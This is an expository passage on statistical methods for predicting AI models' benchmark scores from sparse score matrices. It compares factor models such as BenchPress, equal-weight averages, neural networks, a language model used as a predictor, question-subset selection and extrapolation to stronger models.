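In ten-fold cross-validation, Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098 for the sigmoid, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and an R² of 0.86. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 did equally well, so the accuracy doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve.

Ho and colleagues also used ability to predict a measure outside the matrix, the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models, and the R² on the rest was 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but with only about ten models in common. Combining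 many benchmarks therefore predicted the time horizon better than a typical single benchmark did.

The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest tests. If almost every model scores near zero, the data show only the flat bottom of the curve, and many combinations of slope and difficulty fit them. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would make its predictions for stronger models too low. Most scores in their data on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, were low, so this weakness affects a test that matters for evaluating dangerous abilities.

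### BenchPress

BenchPress, the predictor of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, also works with a patchy matrix but allows models of equal overall strength to have different profiles. It first applies the logit transform to all percentage scores and leaves other scales, such as Codeforces ratings, as they are. It then standardizes each benchmark's column by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. On this scale, x = 1 means one standard deviation better than the average of the models tested on that benchmark. The prediction for model m on benchmark b is

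x̂(m, b) = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u_m₁v_b₁ + u_m₂v_b₂

The first term is the average over all known cells, and the next two are the model's and the benchmark's offsets from it. The last two terms form a correction, which multiplies each of the model's two numbers u by the benchmark's matching number v. If the first v is high for coding benchmarks and low for mathematics, a positive first u raises a model's predicted coding scores relative to its mathematics scores. A table of these corrections is called a rank-2 matrix.

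Standardization has already set every benchmark's average to zero on the known cells, so x̄ and x̄_b are zero and the formula shortens to

x̂(m, b) = x̄_m + u_m₁v_b₁ + u_m₂v_b₂

BenchPress thus predicts a model's standardized score on a benchmark by adding a correction, based on the model's profile, to its average standardized score. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the correction for some benchmark is −0.3. If that benchmark's logit scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, BenchPress predicts 0.2 on the logit scale, or 55%. Without the correction, it would predict 62%.

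To find u and v, BenchPress minimizes

Σ (x − x̂)² + λ(Σu² + Σv²)

where the first sum covers known cells only and λ is 0.1. The products of unknowns make this hard to solve in one step, but if the v numbers are fixed, each model's u numbers come from a small ridge regression with two features. The algorithm solves those regressions, then fixes u and solves for v in the same way, and repeats. This procedure is called alternating least squares. Because it can end in different places depending on where it starts, BenchPress averages the results of several random starts.

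### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors with a simpler algorithm, Soft-Impute. It fills the blank cells with guesses, keeps only the r strongest patterns in the completed table, and uses them to revise the guesses, repeating until the guesses stop changing. They varied r and measured the error on hidden scores. The error was lowest at r = 2, with or without the logit transform, and rose for larger values, presumably because the extra factors fitted noise.

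The BenchPress paper concludes that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. BenchPress itself uses three numbers per model, the model's average and two corrections, whereas Soft-Impute has no separate average. The test is good evidence that a few factors are enough, but weaker evidence that exactly two is the right number.

Their second line of evidence comes from blocks of the matrix without gaps.

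| Benchmarks | Models | Variation explained by one component | By two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The claim that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation rests on these four blocks, three of which have only 6 to 11 models. The last block has six models, which after centring can differ in at most five independent directions, so two components would capture at least 40% of its variation whatever the data. The block with 42 models covers only four benchmarks, so its minimum is 50%. The actual figures are far above these minimums, but the first component accounts for most of the variation, and the second adds 6 to 13 percentage points.

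With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points over about 20,000 predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of transforms and methods, and the best were almost tied. Averages of one-feature regressions had a median error of 4.64 points but could predict only 84% of the hidden scores, while BenchPress predicted all of them. A small neural network was not among the 15 most accurate configurations. A language model was more accurate than BenchPress only when it was given the names of models and benchmarks.

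The predictions also preserved much of the order between models. BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of pairs of models on the same benchmark with at least one hidden score, which corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.68. It correctly ordered 92.1% of the pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points.

### Five benchmarks for the rest

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for a small set of benchmarks that could predict the rest. They added one benchmark at a time, trying every remaining candidate and keeping the one that gave the lowest median error in predicting all models' other scores. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the same five as in the example of the evaluator at a government institute, and they gave a median error of 3.93 points. When the researchers allowed only tests that are cheap to run, the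 set became GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing in several programming languages), MATH-500 and AIME 2026, with a median error of 4.55 points.

Both figures are too optimistic for a new model. The five benchmarks were chosen using the same matrix on which the errors were measured, so the selection could fit chance patterns in the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the results do not estimate how well the set would transfer, and they advise repeating the search whenever the matrix changes. Even on this matrix, minimizing percentage error instead of error in points replaced Codeforces with AIME 2024.

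Like the test on 27 later releases, this calculation wrongly counts measured scores as predictions with zero error. If all 84 models had results on all five benchmarks, 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%, would be counted this way. The reported median of 3.93 points would then be only the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress predicted. Some models lack some of the five scores, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the median error on the predicted scores must be above 3.93 points.

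Benchmark sets chosen by the search still gave clearly more accurate predictions than random sets of the same size. On the 27 later releases, also with five known scores, the median error was 4.83 points under the same favourable scoring.

### What the factors seem to measure

The first factor looks like general capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the missing scores in their matrix, applied principal component analysis and found that all 133 benchmarks had weights, or loadings, of the same sign on the first component. The loadings ranged from 0.042 to 0.097, whereas equal loadings would all be 0.087. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on this component, and small or old models scored lowest. More than three quarters of the filled-in matrix consists of predictions, so the filling method could have made the loadings look more uniform than they are. But the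 known scores alone support the same interpretation, since 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first factor.

The first component in Ruan and colleagues' data was also a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Their almost complete table of older models therefore gave much the same first factor as a sparse table of frontier models.

The meaning of the second factor is less clear. In the BenchPress matrix, coding and long-context benchmarks are at one end, and competition mathematics and agentic web search are at the other. CyberGym, the test of reproducing software vulnerabilities, is at the same end as mathematics and web search. The factor doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than the much newer GPT-5.5. Ruan and colleagues found a different second component, with mathematics and coding on the same side, and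 a third that mainly reflected programming. Such differences are expected because the second component depends on which benchmarks and models are in the table.

In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham called his second component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. The errors of their one-factor model show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix bugs in real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for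 different abilities.

A 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite, connects the second factor with task preparation, meaning how much a model has trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. These explanations can all be true at once, because a company that wants good coding models will train them on coding tasks. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether models differ in ability or in practice. They need other evidence, such as a comparison of the same model trained with and without practice on one kind of task.

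For prediction, the size of the second factor matters more than its name. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialized model may receive a low index value even if it is very capable in its own field. A single factor would then underestimate a model built to find software vulnerabilities, and a second factor would help only if the model's known scores revealed the specialization. Comparisons with people show the limits of a single scale even more clearly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most humans score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but near chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index cannot reproduce both patterns, so the analysis uses four skill axes.

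### Why equal weights can be enough

If the loadings on the first factor are nearly equal, a plain average of standardized scores should do almost as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a rank correlation of 0.893 between the first factor and each model's average standardized score. The two differ partly because the average covers only the benchmarks that a model has taken.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general case for such averages in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He argued that an equally weighted sum of standardized features often predicts about as well as a regression with fitted weights, and sometimes better when there is little data. The analyst has to choose relevant features and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. His examples were judgements about people, such as selecting students, but the argument is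 statistical and applies equally to benchmark scores.

One reason is that weights matter little when features are strongly correlated. Suppose that every pair among p standardized features has the correlation r. The correlation between a sum with positive weights w and a sum with equal weights is then

R = 1 / √(1 + (1 − r)k² / [1 + (p − 1)r])

where k is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. For five benchmarks with r = 0.8 and weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, R is 0.995. Although the last benchmark counts five times as much as the first, the two sums order models almost identically.

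The other reason is that estimating weights adds error. With eight source models and the same unavoidable error, the earlier formula for ordinary regression gives a squared error about three times as large with five fitted coefficients as with one, which is all an equally weighted average needs. The average therefore predicts better unless the ideal weights would cut the unavoidable squared error to less than a third of its value under equal weights. That is unlikely when the benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, but possible when the target depends on a special skill. BenchPress compromises by starting from the equally weighted average and adding a penalized correction.

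Weighting benchmarks equally gives more weight to the abilities that more benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would double its influence on their estimates, even though the questions would be the same. A plain average has the same problem, so a matrix with many mathematics contests will favour models that are good at mathematics.

### Ability, scale or test format

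A general factor that predicts well might still not measure ability. Kearns raises this objection from the standpoint of construct validity, the question of whether a test measures what its name promises. Larger models do better on most tasks, so a factor inferred from scores alone may be little more than a stand-in for model size. Test format could also contribute. The standard factor model in psychology is

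x = Lf + e

where x holds the observed scores, f the factors, L the loadings, and e the errors peculiar to each test, such as those caused by awkward instructions. Principal component analysis has no term like e, so its components can absorb the quirks of individual tests.

Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, which keeps the error term and lets model size influence the factors directly. He applied it to 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A standard factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. Model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. The structured model instead produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

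The logit transform alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, so this change doesn't show that the factor was a stand-in for size. When Kearns fitted a version with the transform but without model size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%. In the structured model, size still accounted for 38% and 55% of the variation in the large factors. Removing the influence of size from the scores lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

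His comparison of predictors is a more direct test. He withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared errors, on a transformed scale similar to the logit, were as follows.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error | Without the temporal sequences task |
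|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Predictions from the principal components had less than half the error of predictions from model size, so the components contain information that the number of parameters does not. They may still reflect scale in a wider sense, because the amount and quality of training data also differ between models of the same size.

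The structured model had lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but Kearns reports that its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that advantage came from one task, on reasoning about sequences of events. A paired test, which compares the two methods task by task, gives p ≈ 0.18 on his published errors. His results therefore don't establish that a separate error term and an explicit role for size make predictions more accurate.

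This comparison does not rule out the concern about test format. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, and the same software scored them all by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. A model that handles this format well would score higher on the withheld task as well as on the other 18, so a factor that partly measured skill with the format would still predict accurately. The same factor could mislead an evaluator who used multiple-choice scores to predict performance on a cyberattack exercise, which requires a long series of actions.

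## Flexible predictors and how they compare on familiar models

A one- or two-factor predictor assumes that every model follows the same curves, so two models with the same factor values and the same average get the same predictions on every benchmark. A flexible predictor can drop this assumption. For example, it can capture interactions, where the meaning of one result depends on another. A high score in a mathematics contest usually indicates strong reasoning, but it's less convincing if the model does badly on newly written problems of the same kind. A weighted sum adds the same amount for the contest score in both cases. Adding a product of the two features changes this:

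ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

One more point on x₁ now raises the prediction by w₁ + w₁₂x₂, which depends on the other score.

Flexible predictors can also fit different curves to different kinds of model. Suppose reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, score 10 points higher in mathematics than in science, while other models score 20 points lower. With equal numbers of both, a single line fitted to all the models would predict mathematics scores 5 points below science scores and be wrong by 15 points for every model. A neural network that is also given the model's type can fit a separate line to each type, but it must learn each line from only part of the data, which in the BenchPress matrix would mean 51 reasoning models and 31 others.

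A predictor can also use information from outside the score matrix. When the predictor is a language model, its training data may include what a benchmark tests, which developers concentrate on coding, or even what score a model obtained. This information can help even when the matrix has few results.

### Early success on BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers, and BIG-Bench Hard is a selection from it. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results for 51 models on 313 tasks. The models come from six families, including GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher. Each record gives the model's family and number of parameters, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt (0, 1, 2, 3 or 5) and the score. The records cover about 70% of the possible combinations of model, task and number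 of examples, while the BenchPress matrix has results in 23.3% of its cells.

Ye and colleagues compared factor methods and nearest-neighbour averages with random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Boosting fits small decision trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier trees. On a random holdout, boosted trees and a neural network did best, with an R² above 0.95 and a root mean squared error below 5 points on a 100-point scale.

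The factor methods were much less accurate, but they also had less information. They identified each model only by name, so they couldn't use the fact that a model with 8 billion parameters lies between the 2-billion and 64-billion models in the same family. The trees and networks received the number of parameters as a feature, so part of their advantage may come from better features rather than greater flexibility.

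The random holdout was also easy to predict. The data contain an average of about 3.5 results for the same model on the same task, each with a different number of examples in the prompt. When one of these results was held out at random, two or more of the others were typically still available for fitting. A model's score with two examples is easy to predict from its scores with one and three.

Ye and colleagues therefore made the test harder in steps. In the strictest version, they chose whole families and whole tasks and hid every result for those families on those tasks. The predictor still had results for those families on other tasks and for other families on those tasks. R² fell from above 0.95 to 0.86, leaving 14% of the variation unexplained. The neural network lost less accuracy than the boosted trees as the test became harder. Even the 0.86 partly reflects how well the predictor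 had learned which tasks are easy, because average scores differ greatly between tasks.

Pooling data from different model families improved predictions. Ye and colleagues' neural network predicted Gopher's results with an R² of 0.87 when fitted to all six families, but only 0.74 when fitted to Gopher alone. Results were harder to predict for larger models. The network was nearly as accurate on tasks where ability appears suddenly as models grow (R² of 0.94) as on other tasks (0.95), probably because its training data included the same jump in other models or with other prompts. In the harder tests, however, it often overestimated scores and sometimes predicted jumps that did not happen, errors that would be false alarms on a test of dangerous abilities.

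The fitted network also helped choose tests. It represents each task by a list of learned numbers, and tasks with similar numbers tend to have similar patterns of results. Ye and colleagues grouped the tasks by these numbers and picked one from each group. Scores on the resulting sets predicted a new model family's other scores about as well as the best of 5,000 random sets, or better. A search through random sets had already found eight tasks that were as informative for this purpose as the 24 in BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen for difficulty rather than prediction.

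### Twelve methods on a sparse matrix

The BenchPress matrix has less than a twentieth as many results as the BIG-bench data, with at most one score for each model on each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it to compare 84 combinations of twelve prediction methods and seven ways of transforming the scores. The transformations included the logit, the logarithm, the square root, ranks within each benchmark, and leaving the scores unchanged. The researchers tuned each method's settings on scores set aside from the fitting data, without using the hidden test scores.

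The table gives the results on the logit scale. The median percentage error measures each error relative to the true score, so a prediction of 54 for a true score of 50 is off by 8%.

| Method | Basis of the prediction | Median percentage error | Hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions across models | Similar models' scores, one regression each | 7.75% | 72% |
| BenchPress | Model's average plus two corrections | 7.77% | 100% |
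| Regressions across benchmarks | Related benchmarks, one regression each | 7.95% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute | The two strongest patterns in the matrix | 8.49% | 100% |
| Nearest models | Average score of the most similar models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Neural network | All of the model's known scores | 9.65% | 100% |
| Non-negative factors | Factors that cannot go below zero | 10.12% | 100% |
| Nuclear norm | A penalty that favours few patterns | 10.97% | 100% |
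| Nearest benchmarks | Model's scores on the most correlated benchmarks | 11.15% | 100% |
| Model average | Model's overall strength | 11.83% | 100% |
| Probabilistic factors | Factors without separate averages | 13.07% | 100% |
| Benchmark average | Other models' average on the benchmark | 15.56% | 100% |

By this measure too, BenchPress is nearly tied with the one-feature regressions, though their errors cover only the scores they could predict. The neural network's lowest error, reached with ranks in place of scores, was 9.59%, about 23% higher than that of BenchPress.

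That network takes all 133 benchmark scores as inputs, with zeros for missing ones, passes them through 32 hidden units and returns 133 predictions. It has 8,677 fitted numbers, more than three for every known score in the matrix, whereas the two corrections in BenchPress need 434. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained it to reproduce the same known scores it received as inputs, so it could do well in training partly by copying them. Hiding some known scores from the inputs and training the network to predict them would have matched its actual task of predicting missing scores.

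The network was basic, with a fixed size and only three learning rates to choose from. The comparison included no random forests or boosted trees, and it used no features such as model size or type. The results are good evidence that a simple predictor works well on a matrix of this size, but weak evidence about how well a carefully designed flexible predictor would do.

A simple form doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also adapted the method of Ruan and colleagues, which fits each target to a few capability numbers derived from a fixed block of benchmarks. With the eight benchmarks that had the most results, its median percentage error was 9.85%, slightly worse than the network's. The error rose to 21.87% when the researchers filled in the whole matrix before applying the method. Unlike BenchPress, the version with eight benchmarks ignores every score outside its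 block.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the comparison on their larger August 2026 matrix, which has 4,905 scores after filtering. BenchPress had the smallest median error in points, 4.43, and no neural network was among the 15 best configurations. They also tested BenchPress on a matrix of 24,879 scores built from the public collection Every Eval Ever. Its median error was 2.89 points, compared with 7.00 for guessing each benchmark's median. They did not test a flexible predictor on that matrix, which would have given a neural network more data to learn from.

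### A language model as predictor

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. For each one, the prompt listed the target model's known scores and five similar models with their scores on the target benchmark. They chose the five by correlation with the target model, from those that shared at least five known benchmarks with it. One condition used the real names of models and benchmarks, and the other used neutral labels.

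| Predictor | Names shown | Median error (points) | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.50 | 5.86% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.70 | 7.89% |
| BenchPress | No | 4.63 | 7.77% |

When the prompts left out names, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress, even though each prompt contained only a small part of the matrix. It also did better than averaging similar models' scores, which had an error of at least 9.26% in the earlier comparison. The prompt asked for a quick estimate without calculations, so GPT-5.5 might have done better with a prompt that allowed more reasoning.

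Names lowered the median error by 1.20 points. One explanation is memory, because many of the hidden scores had appeared in public announcements and leaderboards that could be in GPT-5.5's training data. Only a modest amount of exact recall would be needed. Suppose that the errors without names follow an exponential distribution with a median of 4.70, so that about 40% of them are below 3.50. If GPT-5.5 remembered 16% of the scores exactly and predicted the rest as before, the share of errors below 3.50 would be

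0.16 + 0.84 × 0.40 ≈ 0.50

and the median would fall to 3.50. Recalling about one score in six could therefore account for the whole improvement.

The comparison doesn't show that this happened. A name can also reveal that a benchmark consists of hard mathematics problems or that a model belongs to a family known for coding. Only the prompts with names stated each benchmark's scale, which would help with measures such as Codeforces ratings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the advantage to memory of models and benchmarks in a broad sense, including their reputations and meaning. Testing GPT-5.5 on models released after its training data ended would help separate these explanations, because that data could include the benchmarks but not those models' scores.

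GPT-5.5 cannot draw on published scores when it predicts results for an unreleased model, and an internal model name gives it little information. It may still have learned about the benchmarks in training, so its error would probably fall between the results with and without names. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that GPT-5.5 needs a paid query for every batch of predictions, whereas BenchPress fills the whole matrix after one fit.

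Language models can also predict results from written descriptions alone, with no scores in the prompt (Park and colleagues, 2025, cited by Zeng and Papailiopoulos). This approach could give an estimate for a benchmark that no model has taken, where a factor method has no results to fit. The estimate would depend entirely on what the language model already knows about similar tests.

### When combinations of answers help

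Interactions have a clearer benefit when the features are answers to individual questions. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess, but correct answers to two related hard questions are better evidence of ability. Bowyer and colleagues tested whether combinations of answers improve predictions from a core set of questions. They used public results for 448 models on seven benchmarks and for about 80 models on six others, with every answer marked right or wrong. They picked source models from across the full range of scores and predicted the scores of the rest, so this tested interpolation.

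A core set of 50 questions has 1,225 pairs, far too many for separate coefficients estimated from 30 source models without a penalty. Kernel ridge regression includes all the pairs without listing them. It compares the new model's answers, x, with those of each source model i through a similarity function called a kernel:

κ(x, xᵢ) = (x · xᵢ + 1)²

For right-or-wrong answers, x · xᵢ is the number of core questions that both models answered correctly. Multiplying out the square produces a constant, a term for each question and a term for each pair of questions. The predicted full score is then

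ŷ = a₁κ(x, x₁) + … + a_Mκ(x, x_M)

for M source models, so the fit needs only M weights, which a ridge penalty restrains. If the new model shares 30 correct answers with one source model and 20 with another, the similarities are 31² = 961 and 21² = 441. The closer source model has 2.2 times the similarity of the other, compared with 1.5 times without the square.

Bowyer and colleagues choose the core set by minimum redundancy and maximum relevance, a standard method for selecting features. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two questions,

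I(q₁, q₂) = Σ p(a, b) log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of right and wrong answers, and each p is a share of the source models. Suppose that 15 of 30 source models answer each question correctly. If the same 15 models get both right, the mutual information is 1 bit and the second question adds nothing. If 12 models get both right, it is about 0.28 bits.

The procedure starts with the question that has the highest mutual information with the full score. It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio

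(mutual information with the full score) / (average mutual information with the questions already chosen)

A candidate question with 0.58 bits of information about the full score and an overlap of 0.80 bits has a ratio of 0.73. Another with only 0.30 bits about the full score but an overlap of 0.10 bits has a ratio of 3.0, so it ranks higher. In practice, the method mostly selects questions of medium difficulty, and its selections change less than those of rival methods when the source models change.

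These are the mean absolute errors on the seven benchmarks, with 30 source models and core sets of 10% of the questions. The average gives less weight to benchmarks where models' scores vary more.

| Choice of questions | Prediction | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 2.80 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 1.93 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge with pairs | 1.86 |
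| Relevant, non-redundant | Ridge | 1.79 |
| Relevant, non-redundant | Ridge with pairs | 1.54 |

Good question selection and plain ridge regression together account for about four fifths of the improvement over a random sample. Adding pairs of answers to the regression lowers the error by a further 0.25 points when the questions are chosen to be relevant and non-redundant, but by only 0.07 points with the best random sets, which is within the margin of error. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole model families on six of the benchmarks, ridge with pairs still had the lowest error, at 1.50 points compared with 1.66 for plain ridge, but the margins of error overlapped.

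Including combinations of three or four answers made predictions worse, probably because the regression fitted noise. Random forests were also less accurate than ridge regression with pairs of answers. With 30 source models, a tree that halves its groups at every split has only one or two models left in each group after four splits.

With only 15 source models, Bowyer and colleagues' method could not reliably identify the most informative questions, and it had higher errors than a method based on item response theory, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. The item response method chooses questions that represent the whole benchmark, which is safer with so little data. The advantage of pairs also shrank as the number of core questions grew relative to the number of source models.

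Pairs did not help on tasks with graded scores, such as the quality of a summary or the share of successful attempts at a programming problem. Plain ridge regression did better on these tasks, presumably because a graded score already contains detail that right-or-wrong answers reveal only in combination. Bowyer and colleagues suggest choosing between the two methods by cross-validation, which takes little time because both are quick to fit. Both methods lose their accuracy advantage on models stronger than the source models.

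### How much data flexibility needs

How much flexibility helps depends on both the number of results and what they contain. Pairs of answers improved predictions with as few as 30 source models because each model had a complete set of answers and the penalty limited the effect of the extra terms. In sparse matrices of about 2,600 to 4,900 benchmark scores, two corrections were enough, and a basic neural network did worse. Networks and boosted trees did clearly better only with tens of thousands of BIG-bench results, which also included useful features such as model size.

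These datasets differ in too many ways to establish a threshold at which a neural network becomes worthwhile. To find one, researchers could take a large matrix of benchmark results with few gaps, remove results at random to create versions with fewer results, and compare the same predictors on each version. They would need to count model families as well as results.

GPT-5.5 wasn't fitted to the matrix, so its advantage when given names depends on public information about the models and benchmarks rather than on having thousands of scores. For a well-known model with a missing score, a language model given the names is the most accurate of these predictors. For an unreleased model on a confidential cyberattack test, it loses much of that advantage, and the evaluator has little reason to prefer it to BenchPress.

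She could still use it as a second opinion. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate how far to trust each BenchPress prediction from how much several predictors disagree and how much related data there is. If BenchPress and GPT-5.5 gave very different estimates for the cyberattack test, she would have reason to run the test.

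## Extrapolating to models stronger than any measured

Most of the comparisons so far tested predictors on models about as strong as the source models. A new frontier model may be stronger than every model in the evaluator's table, and a predictor that is accurate within the table's range of strength can be badly wrong about a stronger model.

An invented benchmark shows how this happens. Suppose that a model of ability a scores

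score = 100 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

and that five source models have abilities of −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. Their scores are 11.9, 18.2, 26.9, 37.8 and 50. A new model has an ability of 3, so its true score is 95.3. An analyst who knows all six abilities, but only the five source scores, could try these predictors.

| Predictor | Largest error on the source models | Prediction for the new model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
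| Straight line | 2.1 | 105.5 | 10 too high |
| Decision tree, one source model per group | 0 | 50 | 45 too low |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 | 0 | 95.3 | 0 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 80 | 0.7 | 78.3 | 17 too low |

The line fits the source models well, with an R² of 0.98, but its predictions continue past 100. The tree's predictions stop at 50, the highest score it was fitted to. A neural network of the kind described earlier is made of straight pieces, so it also continues in a straight line beyond its last bend.

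The sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 is exactly right because the analyst assumed the true shape. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 80 still fits every source model's score to within 0.7 points. That is less than the usual variation between repeated runs, so the analyst could not tell from the source scores alone that the ceiling was wrong. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a fifth of the questions had wrong answer keys, the true ceiling would be about 80, and a sigmoid that rose to 100 would overestimate strong models. Fixing the shape therefore helps in extrapolation only if the shape is right. Evidence for the shape has to come from outside the source scores, such as from an audit of the questions or results from a few stronger models.

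### Fifty questions and a stronger model

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much accuracy real predictors lose on stronger models. They compared 11 ways to estimate a model's full benchmark score from a core set of only 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks that each had complete results for at least 84 models.

For interpolation, they drew 75% of the models at random as source models and predicted the scores of the rest. For extrapolation, they ranked the models by full score, took the weakest half as source models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. They repeated each test 100 times. These are the average errors in percentage points.

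| Questions in the core set | Estimate of the full score | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random | Augmented estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Random | Ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random | Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Chosen by a penalty that removes most questions | Linear regression | 3.6 | 16.6 |
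| Optimized together with the regression | Linear regression | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Typical of clusters | Average weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Typical of clusters | Linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Typical of clusters | Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Typical of clusters | Item response model mixed with weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Ridge regression on a random core set had over a third less error than the plain average in interpolation, but about three times as much in extrapolation. The search through 10,000 sets gave the best results on familiar models, but on stronger ones it did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks.

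Ridge regression and principal components are among the simplest predictors in use, so flexibility can't explain why they failed. Their failures resemble that of Ye and colleagues' neural network, which lost accuracy on unfamiliar model families and tasks.

One reason a regression might fail is that some questions are too hard for every source model. Consider an invented benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The source models solve between 20% and 100% of the easy questions but none of the hard ones, so their full scores range from 10% to 50%. Because results on the hard questions never vary, ridge regression gives those questions coefficients of zero and in effect predicts half the success rate on the easy questions. A stronger model that solves all the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones has a true score of 90%, but the regression predicts about 50%. The plain average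 over a core set with ten questions of each kind would be 90%, because the model would answer 18 of the 20 correctly.

When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt enlarged the core set from 50 to 200 questions, ridge regression's error on stronger models fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, so most of the regression's remaining error must be bias.

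The item response model mixed with a weighted average did much better, with an error of 4.7 points. It uses a sigmoid for each question instead of a straight line, and part of its estimate is an average of the target model's own answers.

### The augmented estimator

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method from other areas of statistics, to use the source models without relying on them for the overall level of the score. The method starts with a core set of n questions drawn at random from a benchmark of N. S_C is the target model's average score on this core set.

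The next step is to fit a ridge regression that predicts that one target model's result on a question from the source models' results on the same question. Each core question is a data point and each source model is a feature. The fitted regression can predict the target model's result on every question in the benchmark, including those it was not tested on. Let P_C be the average prediction over the core set and P_all the average over the whole benchmark.

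The analyst could report P_all, but any bias in the regression would carry over to the estimate. On the core set, where the true results are available, the regression is too high on average by P_C − S_C. Subtracting this error gives

estimate = P_all − (P_C − S_C) = S_C + (P_all − P_C)

The right-hand side starts from the plain average and corrects it if the sampled questions are unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model solves 60% of the core set, and the regression's predictions average 60% over the core set and 63% over the whole benchmark. The core questions were evidently slightly harder for the source models than the rest, so the estimate rises to 63%.

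Now suppose the regression underestimates the target model by 20 points on every question. Both averages fall by 20 points, their difference stays at 3, and the estimate is still 63%. If the source models' results carry no information about the target model, the best the regression can do is predict the same value for every question. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is the plain average.

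This protection depends on choosing the core set at random. If the regression is fixed in advance, random selection makes P_C equal to P_all on average, so the correction adds no bias, however poor the regression is. Fitting the regression to the core set introduces some bias, but this disappears as the core set grows.

The gain over the plain average depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual results across questions. The variance of the estimate falls by a share of up to

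ρ² / (1 + n/N)

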